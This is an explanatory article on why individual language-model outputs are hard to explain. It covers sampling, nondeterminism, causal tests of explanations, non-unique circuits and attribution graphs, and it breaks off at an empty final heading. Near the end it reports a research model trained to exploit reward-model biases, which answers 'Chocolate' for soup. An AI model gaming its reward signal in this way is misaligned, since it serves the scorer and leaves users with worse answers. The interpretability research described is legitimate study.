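# Why researchers cannot yet explain individual language-model outputs, and what that means for predicting behaviour

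## How a language model produces an output

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A user gives it a prompt, and it builds a reply, called the output, by repeatedly calculating which fragment of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do "agents", programs that let a model take actions such as searching the web or editing files.

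A language model produces its output by doing arithmetic on lists of numbers, and anyone who runs the model on their own machines can store every one of those numbers. But researchers can seldom explain, in terms a person could use, why a model gave a particular answer. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Following one prompt through the model helps show why this is hard.

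### From words to vectors

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, uses the example of a three-word message to a customer-service agent, "refund order please". A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In this example, each word is one token. The tokens come from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which in current models has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.

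The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. Hydari and Iqbal shrink these vectors to two numbers so that a reader can do the sums by hand, but real models use far longer ones. DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of its two new models, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and works with vectors of 7,168 numbers.

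### Layers, attention and the residual stream

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 61 of them in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A standard layer has two parts. The first, attention, carries information from one token position to another. For each position, the model calculates three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update the vector at "please", it compares the query at "please" with the key at each of the three words by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. In the toy example, this gives 0.5 for "refund", 1.0 for "order" and 0.2 for "please". After a rescaling step, the softmax formula (worked through below) turns these results into weights of about 31, 44 and 25 percent. The model uses these weights to average the three value vectors, so the result at "please" also contains information about the order and the refund.

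The second part, the feed-forward unit, handles each position separately. It converts the vector into a longer one, applies a simple non-linear function (for example, setting all negative numbers to zero) and converts the result back to the original length. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, attention mainly moves and combines information across the text, while feed-forward units often transform it and retrieve facts.

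Both parts add their result to the vector that came in. They do not replace it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and if one leaves out some rescaling steps, its state after layer L is a plain sum:

*state after layer L = embedding + everything that attention and feed-forward units have added in layers 1 to L*

The list of numbers at a given layer and token is called an activation. Because each component's output is added to a running total, researchers can in principle work out how much each one contributed. Newer designs complicate this analysis. DeepSeek-V4-Pro makes the residual stream four times wider and mixes its strands between layers. Each layer also contains 384 specialised feed-forward units, only six of which process any given token, plus one that processes every token.

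### From scores to a token

When the last layer has finished, the model uses the vector at the final position to score every token in the vocabulary. In the toy example this vector is (1.0, 0.5). Each candidate token has a learned vector of its own, and the score is again a sum of products, plus a small constant for some tokens. The candidates here are names of actions the agent could take. For *lookup_order*, whose vector is (2.0, 1.0), the score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. For *escalate_case* it is 1.35, and for *ask_clarify* 1.0. (Hydari and Iqbal have a fourth candidate, omitted here to keep the arithmetic short.)

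Scores are not yet probabilities. Softmax converts them: raise the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divide each result by the total. A setting called temperature, T, divides the scores beforehand:

*probability of token i = exp(score i / T) / sum of exp(score j / T) over all tokens j*

At T = 1 the three exponentials are 12.18, 3.86 and 2.72, which add up to 18.76, so the probability of *lookup_order* is 12.18 / 18.76, or about 65 percent. At T = 0.5 the same scores make *lookup_order* much more probable.

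| Candidate token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.50 | 0.870 | 0.649 |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.206 |
| ask_clarify | 1.00 | 0.043 | 0.145 |

The software now draws a token. One simple way is to lay the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and pick a random point on it. At T = 1, *lookup_order* covers the stretch from 0 to 0.649 and *escalate_case* the stretch from 0.649 to 0.855. If the random number is 0.70, the system escalates the case, although looking up the order was three times as likely. At T = 0.5, the same number falls within the *lookup_order* stretch.

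The chosen token is added to the text, and the model runs again to score the candidates for the next one. An output of 500 tokens takes 500 runs, and an early difference can change everything after it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different continuations of just 20 tokens, so nobody can learn how a model behaves by listing all its possible replies.

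### Why the same prompt can give different outputs

The random draw is the best-known source of variation, and operators can control it. Computers generate the "random" numbers with a fixed procedure, so the same starting point (the seed) gives the same series of draws. Operators can also remove the draw by setting the temperature to zero, which in practice makes the software always choose the highest-scoring token.

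Outputs can still vary at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the openly available model Qwen3-235B. This produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including Feynman's date of birth. For his birthplace, 992 then continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

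The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, and with three digits 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. The total of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changes of order to how graphics chips schedule many parallel threads. Thinking Machines dispute this part of the explanation. They point out that the operations a model uses to generate text give identical results when repeated on identical input. They argue that the order changes because the server processes a varying number of other users' requests in the same batch, and the chip adds in a different order for different batch sizes. When they swapped in routines that keep the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts came out the same, which is good evidence for their account, at least in this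 set-up.

Rounding errors are tiny and matter only where two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Yuan and colleagues show a case where a model gave "know" 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run, but gave "know" 46.64 percent and "have" 46.65 percent in another. The effects can be large in models that write long reasoning before they answer. One small reasoning model was tested on a set of competition mathematics problems with 12 combinations of chip type, chip number and batch size, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The spread disappeared with a more precise number format.

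Engineers have since made progress on this, but standard software does not fully solve the problem. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026, *Vosti*) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. Most configurations reproduced the scores exactly with one model, but every configuration gave some mismatches with another, Gemma3-4B. Their own program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

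This randomness accounts only for the differences between runs, though people sometimes treat it as the reason language models are hard to explain. Rounding explains why eight texts in a thousand contained "New York City", but not why the two continuations were so close that rounding could decide between them, or why both were far ahead of "Boston". Similarly, the random number 0.70 explains why the toy system picked *escalate_case* on that occasion, but not why *escalate_case* had a score of 1.35. A program like Vosti could return the same text every time without helping researchers explain the scores that led to it.

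### Where the scores come from

The scores depend on the prompt and on the model's parameters, the numbers that fill all the tables used in the steps above. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion are used to process any one token. Nobody chooses the parameters by hand. Quanta Magazine's 2025 article *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how developers start with random parameters and have the model predict the next word in a passage of real text. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. DeepSeek-AI trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens of text.

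Engineers write the code for this procedure and choose the data and the layout of the network, but they do not write rules about refunds or Feynman's birthplace. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms that result. One of its examples is a small model that other researchers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The model learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves, rather than the adding and carrying a person might use. Researchers identified this method only after the model had learned it.

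Some of the training procedure relies on trial and error. DeepSeek-AI found two techniques that prevented sudden jumps in the model's error during training, but acknowledges that there is not yet a full theoretical explanation of why they work.

After this first stage, a model can continue almost any kind of text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers teach it to do so in post-training. They first train it on examples of good responses, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. DeepSeek-AI did this separately for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, then trained a single model to imitate the resulting specialists. A chatbot's helpful first-person voice, and much of its readiness to answer or decline,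 come largely from post-training. Like the first stage, post-training works by adjusting parameters, so it leaves no list of written rules to consult later.

Post-training also encourages many current models to write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the final answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have significantly improved capabilities with techniques that use more computing power for such intermediate steps. The model generates a chain of thought token by token, like any other text, and each token becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow.

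### What the numbers stand for

Interpreting an activation one number at a time mostly fails, because single units in a network (neurons) tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are usually directions in the activations, or particular patterns spread across many numbers. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's strength should predict whether a certain concept is present, and that altering the feature should change the behaviour connected with that concept.

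One explanation for why a single neuron can respond to several concepts is superposition. In superposition, a model represents many more features in an activation than the activation has numbers, by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work showing that neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

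### A complete record without a reason

In the toy example, the record of the final scoring step fits on a few lines, and a reader can check the score of 2.5 by hand. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, recording just one vector of 7,168 numbers per layer produces about 437,000 numbers per token, excluding the fourfold widening and anything calculated inside the layers. Computers routinely store and search larger files, so size is only part of the difficulty. The numbers also have no labels, because nobody knew what they were for.

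A complete record of the calculations behind an output does not explain it. As Quanta Magazine puts it, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation", and they are little help in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt. A customer who asks why the system escalated the case could receive every multiplication behind the score of 1.35, all of them correct, and still not know why. Researchers have built tools to reduce such a record to something readable, such as attribution graphs, which trace the features behind one output token, but they disagree about what a summary must achieve to count as an explanation.

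## What counts as explaining one output

The question "why did it say that?" can mean at least five different things. An example helps distinguish them. Interpretability researchers often use the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, and GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, can do it.

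### Five questions about "Mary"

The person may want to know which parts of the prompt mattered. One way to find out is to blank out a word and see how far the score of the answer falls. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from Guide Labs, define this as:

*importance of word i = score of the answer with the full prompt − score with word i blanked out*

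In the example, the second "John" should matter a great deal, because it is the only word that shows who did the giving. If it were changed to "Mary", the sensible continuation would be "John". The word "apple" should matter much less.

Explaining which internal steps produced the answer requires a description of the computation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) use a simple candidate in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If A and B are the two names in order of appearance, the model detects whether the names follow the pattern ABBA (Mary, John, John, and now Mary) or ABAB, then outputs A for the first pattern and B for the second. Other researchers have located a group of attention heads in GPT-2 Small that handles the task, but only experiments on a real model's activations can settle whether it follows this rule.

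People often want to know why the model gave one answer rather than a particular alternative, and the explanation depends on the alternative. The model scores "Mary" above "John" because of who gave the apple. It scores "Mary" above "the" because it favours a name at this point, which may have little to do with the second "John". *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) therefore measures the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out.

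Another approach looks for an explanation in the training data. Madsen and colleagues built a model, Steerling-8B, that retrieves training passages whose internal representations resemble that of its output. For "Mary", such a system might return stories in which one person hands something to another. The team states that this shows similarity, not causation. To show causation, researchers would have to estimate how the model would have turned out without those passages in its training data.

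Finally, the person may be asking what reason would justify the answer. John is the giver, people seldom give things to themselves, and Mary is the only other person in the sentence. Anyone can check this reasoning without examining the model, so it isn't evidence of how the model produced the answer. A model that always repeated the first name in the prompt would also write "Mary" here. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the difference between a justification and a cause matters. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "El doctor". The translation is defensible because Spanish requires a gender and the masculine is the default, but the model may have produced it because it associates doctors with men.

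### Faithful, complete and comprehensible

Mechanistic interpretability mostly deals with the internal steps, and researchers want an account of those steps to be faithful, complete and comprehensible. A faithful account matches what actually caused the output, a complete account covers most of the relevant computation, and a comprehensible account is one that a person can follow and use.

A full replay of the arithmetic is perfectly faithful and complete, but no person could use it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formalises this point. It defines an interpretation of a circuit as a more abstract causal model whose output stays within a set distance of the circuit's own. Under this definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful". In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger,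 Harding and Icard (2025) ask readers to imagine neuroscientists who can record and alter every neuron in a brain at will. Many authors have argued that such scientists would still be far from explaining thought. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers already have roughly this access to artificial networks.

By contrast, a short explanation such as "The model wrote 'Mary' because John was the giver" is easy to follow, but it leaves out almost all of the computation and may be false. Shortening an explanation always makes it less complete, but it stays faithful if what remains is still true of the model.

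Madsen and colleagues designed Steerling-8B to make the missing part visible. Just before the model scores the next token, it passes its internal state through a layer of named concepts, so that each score is a plain sum:

*score of the answer = contributions of the named concepts + unexplained remainder*

Suppose a token's score of 2.5 consists of 1.4 from a concept labelled "customer orders", 0.6 from "refunds" and 0.5 from the remainder. The named concepts then account for 80 percent of the score, but a label can mislead. Madsen and colleagues describe a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The sum would still give the variable's correct effect on the score, but someone who read only the label would miss part of the information the model was using.

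### Agreement and validity

Nobody has the true explanation of an output at hand to compare a proposed one with, so faithfulness needs an indirect check. Madsen and colleagues break it down into two conditions. Under the first, agreement, the explanation must imply how much the score will change if someone alters the input or an internal variable, and the actual change must come close:

*| actual change in score − predicted change in score | ≤ tolerance*

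Suppose an explanation implies that blanking out "refund" will lower a score by 0.8, but the score falls by 0.7. The error is 0.1, so the explanation passes at a tolerance of 0.2 and fails at 0.05.

The second condition, validity, requires the alteration to produce the kind of input the model was trained on. If researchers replace a word with a row of zeros, and the model has never processed such an input, its score may drop simply because the input is strange, in which case the drop shows little about the word.

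Several common methods can fail these conditions. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations, can fail on agreement because the activations may contain information the model never uses. Methods that delete words from an ordinary model's prompt can fail on validity because the altered prompt may be unlike the model's training inputs. Steerling-8B was trained to write by filling in blanks, so a prompt with blanks resembles its training inputs. Its concept scores are a plain sum, so the predicted and actual effects of changing a concept agree exactly.

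That guarantee covers only the step from concepts to score. The layers that decide how active each concept is remain as hard to read as in any other model, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable. Most models in use have no concept layer and were never trained on blanks. Researchers who study these models often use activations from other real prompts to stay close to familiar inputs.

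### Testing an explanation by intervention

A necessity test removes a component, which researchers call ablation, and checks whether the behaviour disappears. Researchers may set the component's activation to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on a contrasting prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which later parts of a model partly compensated for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varied from input to input. A component that contributed to the behaviour can therefore look unnecessary. They compare this with zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. Even a clear effect establishes only that the component matters, not what it does.

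A sufficiency test works the other way round. Researchers keep a proposed circuit, ablate everything else, and see how much of the behaviour survives. Rai and colleagues score this as follows:

*faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)*

Each term is the average lead of the right answer over the wrong one. If "Mary" leads "John" by 4 points in the full model, 0 in the ablated model and 3 in the circuit alone, the circuit scores 0.75. The score can be above 1 or below 0. This sense of "faithfulness" is narrower than the general one, since a circuit could reproduce the full model's lead without anyone knowing what its parts compute.

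Researchers test a claim about what a component computes by copying an activation from one prompt's run into another's. For example, the base prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which has the pattern ABBA. The source prompt might be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave an apple to", which has the pattern ABAB and the answer "Bob". Researchers run the source prompt and save the activation that supposedly holds the pattern. They then run the base prompt, replace the same activation with the saved one, and let the model finish.

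If the activation holds the pattern, the model should now treat Mary and John as an ABAB case and answer "John". If it holds the answer itself, the model should say "Bob". If it plays no part, the model should still say "Mary". Using different names in the two prompts distinguishes these three hypotheses.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the model does what the proposed algorithm predicts. In the notation of Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, slightly simplified:

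*IIA = (1/N) × sum over N swaps of [model's answer after the swap = algorithm's answer after the swap]*

The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. The model's answers in the following four swaps are invented.

| Base prompt | Pattern of the source prompt | Algorithm's answer | Model's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave (ABBA) | ABAB | John | John | 1 |
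| Mary and John … John gave (ABBA) | ABBA | Mary | Mary | 1 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave (ABAB) | ABBA | Mary | John | 0 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave (ABAB) | ABAB | John | John | 1 |

The IIA is 3/4, or 0.75, which is less impressive than it looks because the floor in this set-up is 0.5. If the activation played no part, every answer would stay unchanged, and those in the second and fourth rows would still match.

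Real models rarely store a variable such as the pattern in one place, so researchers tend to swap only certain directions within an activation and leave the rest unchanged. In distributed alignment search, an algorithm looks for directions such that swapping them has the effect the proposed explanation predicts. Researchers then measure IIA on new pairs of prompts. The search is useful, but it fits part of the test to the hypothesis being tested.

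### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether tests like these rule out all but one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in many ways. It might compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, or it might compute "first but not second" and "second but not first", then combine the results.

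Working from circuits to algorithms, the team found 85 circuits in this one network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations. The team also worked from algorithms to circuits, testing two algorithms. Both fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and there were 159 ways to locate them in the network. Most of these explanations contradict one another about what the network computes or where.

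As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the count, though only up to about four functions. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

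Sutter and colleagues raise another objection. Distributed alignment search usually considers only straight directions in the activations, so it translates linearly between the activations and the algorithm's variables, but the definition behind the test doesn't require the translation to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to every possible answer.

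They also ran experiments on the Mary-and-John task, training flexible translations for models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of openly available models. The ABAB-ABBA rule reached an IIA of 100 percent even in models with random parameters. Those models had learned nothing, so the translation must have supplied the rule.

Some researchers reply that an explanation need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model, and two that do so equally well can coexist. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and predict the same results. This view is reasonable for an engineer who wants to steer a model, but it helps less when somebody asks whether a particular decision was fair. Lee and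 colleagues imagine training data in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that triggers the masculine form in Spanish then fits "the person is a doctor" and "the person is male" equally well, but only the first reading implies bias. The two readings can be distinguished only on inputs where doctors need not be men.

Others want stricter tests. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, preferring the simplest circuit never narrowed the candidates to one, so they suggest that an explanation should account for every internal state and justify each component it leaves out. Geiger and colleagues place the problem in an older debate about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Early accounts required only some mapping between the system and the computation, and critics showed that this was far too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues argue that the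 question of which mappings to allow is best studied alongside questions about generalisation and prediction.

The results of Sutter and colleagues give that argument some support. A translation trained on one set of names had a low IIA when tested on another, so requiring translations to work on new names would rule out at least some of the spurious matches. Linear translations also followed the model's real performance more closely during training. The researchers lean towards linear translations for this reason but concede that they cannot justify the preference formally. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

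A more modest option is to claim only what all the surviving explanations have in common. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach in *Position*, taking it from the statistics of cause and effect. Evidence narrows the possibilities to a class of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart, and a new kind of test may split the class. For "Mary", all the surviving explanations might include the model representing who gave the apple, but place this in different layers. A researcher could then report with some confidence that the model represents the giver, and leave the layer open.

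### One output or an average

Most of these scores are averages over many prompts, and an average may not hold for the one output that somebody wants explained. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusals. A probe can show that activations at some layer correlate with refusing, and researchers can show that altering those activations makes refusals more common across a set of prompts. Neither result shows what would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it answered. If an edit raises the number of refusals from 40 in 100 prompts to 70, it may have turned 30 answers into refusals, or it may have turned 45 answers into refusals and 15 refusals into answers.

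Unlike a researcher running a medical trial, one studying a language model can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. This shows how the change affects that output, but not what the activation represents or whether the same edit would work on another prompt.

The usual way of finding circuits makes the problem worse. Researchers estimate how much each connection in the model contributes to each answer across examples of a task, average these estimates, and keep the top-ranked connections as "the" circuit for the task. Rai and colleagues tested what happens when the model does not process all the examples in the same way. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used simple additions such as "10 + 50 =" and a memory task called entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model must name the object in one of them. They looked for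 a circuit on each task separately and on an equal mixture of the two, keeping 5 percent of the model's connections each time.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Each single-task circuit did badly on the other task, which suggests that the model handles the two differently. The circuit from the mixture did well on both. Of its connections, 28 percent appeared in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 percent in neither. The mixture circuit was largely two mechanisms combined, but this was not apparent from its high scores.

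The same can happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for instance with three people instead of two, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on such prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The 7 pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other variant are the clearest sign of separate mechanisms, because a one-way result could also mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and something more.

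As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group the examples by which connections seem to matter for each, then look for a circuit for each group. The method separated different tasks cleanly and did well on the 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred, but on the remaining pairs it was not consistently better than random grouping. It also relies on the estimated contributions being right, and nobody yet knows how best to assign a new prompt to a group. A circuit's score of 0.92 on addition therefore doesn't guarantee that the model used that circuit for "10 + 50 =". To find out, researchers have to start from that one prompt, as they do when they build an attribution graph.

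## Tracing the computation behind a single answer

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method for explaining a single output token. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to that token and their effects on each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and reports tests mainly on a small 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

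### Replacing neurons with features

Because most neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers train a second network to re-express the model's activations as features. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from the rest. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises active features. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts in which it is active.

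A sparse autoencoder shows what an activation contains, but not how the model calculated it. A transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward unit and predicts the unit's output, again with only a few active features. Since it does the same job as the unit, researchers can put it in the unit's place. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the feed-forward units in that layer and every later one:

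*strength of a feature = weighted sum of the residual stream at its layer, or 0 if the sum is below a threshold*

*imitated output of the unit in layer L = sum of the contributions of all features in layers 1 to L*

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter diagrams because their features can write to many layers at once. When the 18-layer model completed the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer.

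The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent.

### A replacement model for one prompt

Replacing all the feed-forward units with the transcoder gives a replacement model. When run on its own, the replacement for the 18-layer model picked the same most likely token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 percent confidence. Even so, the replacement differed from the original too often to be a good guide to its answers.

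For each prompt they want to explain, the researchers therefore build a corrected version of the imitation, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each feed-forward unit's real output and the imitated output, and add these differences back as fixed error terms. They also copy the attention weights and the factors the model uses to rescale its vectors from the original run, and hold them constant. The local replacement model then reproduces every score of the original exactly.

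The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation in calculus, which matches a curve at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

In return, the corrections make the arithmetic between features simple. If the attention weights in the "refund order please" example stay at 31, 44 and 25 percent whatever happens, attention merely adds up fixed shares of the three value vectors. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then a single product:

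*effect of feature s on feature t = strength of s × connection weight from s to t*

A feature's strength is the sum of the effects arriving at it, provided the sum is above the threshold. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.2 from a Texas feature (strength 4.0, weight 0.3), 0.9 from a feature that promotes capital cities, and 0.3 from error terms. Its strength is 2.4, half of which comes from the Texas feature. The graph shows each contribution as an arrow between nodes, which are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens.

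### Pruning, labelling and testing

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues measure the loss with a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the input to the graph's important nodes that comes from parts the graph still identifies, and not from error terms or deleted nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, different settings gave these results:

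| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then label the remaining features by hand and merge those that play the same role. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of its features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for this completion, so the researchers treat the three as one.

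The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change the strength of a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph implies. Lindsey and colleagues finalize their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they cannot redraw the groups to suit the results.

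These tests are still coarse. Researchers usually push a whole group of features to a negative value, but the threshold keeps features from going below zero in a normal run. The push may therefore fail the validity condition, which requires alterations the model is used to. Ameisen and colleagues also typically try the intervention over several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. Some agreement is automatic because the procedure holds features fixed up to the layer where the intervention ends, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

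### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A model could do the same, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

Lindsey and colleagues found both a two-step path and a direct one in the graph. On the two-step path, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas features and the capital-name features then strengthen features that promote "Austin". The direct path runs from the Dallas features to "Austin".

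When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that promote capitals barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. These results fit the graph, in which the model finds the state and the kind of answer separately.

The swap is a more demanding test, similar to exchanging activations between the Mary-and-John prompts. The researchers traced a second prompt, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found features for California. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Inserting California should not have produced California's capital if the Texas features had played no part or the model had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas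 to Austin. Replacing Texas with places that are not US states also changed the answer, but sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

The graph did not fully explain this one word. Lindsey and colleagues noticed a late feature that is active when "Austin" is the likely next token but makes the model less likely to write it. They suspect that such features adjust the model's confidence, but are unsure what the features do or why they are so common.

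Other groups can now do similar work on openly available models. Ameisen and colleagues released the code for their graph viewer, and Barez and colleagues list public collections of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier analysis of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct found a very similar two-step circuit for the Dallas question. That analysis used the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, so the two steps are unlikely to be a by-product of Anthropic's transcoder.

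A second case shows how hard it can be to turn a graph into a single reason. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to produce answers that fit the known biases of reward models, the scoring systems used in post-training. One such bias favoured chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features for the reward models' biases contributed only weakly. General cooking features contributed more, which suggests that training had also given the model a direct tendency to mention chocolate. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". The bias and the direct tendency each partly explain the answer, and the bias features' small contribution was enough to decide it.

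### What "about a quarter" means

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they add that this is difficult to quantify precisely. The figure is their informal judgement about prompts they chose themselves, using a tool they built. They do not report a random sample or a rule for what counts as satisfying.

The success rate of a quarter cannot be generalised to everything Claude 3.5 Haiku writes. The prompts in the published cases are mostly short, and the interesting part of the answer is often a single word, which suits the method. The success rate might be much lower for ordinary requests for advice or code. The figure also describes one method and one model in early 2025.

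The researchers acknowledge that even their published cases, which they chose because the method worked, capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their diagrams leave out "boring" features, such as those that indicate only that a prompt is about mathematics, although the model could not answer without them. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output these simplified diagrams account for.

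Failure to find a feature can also be hard to interpret. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began, and altering them changed how the line ended. The researchers found features for such planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model had not planned the rhyme or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

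### Computation missing from the graph

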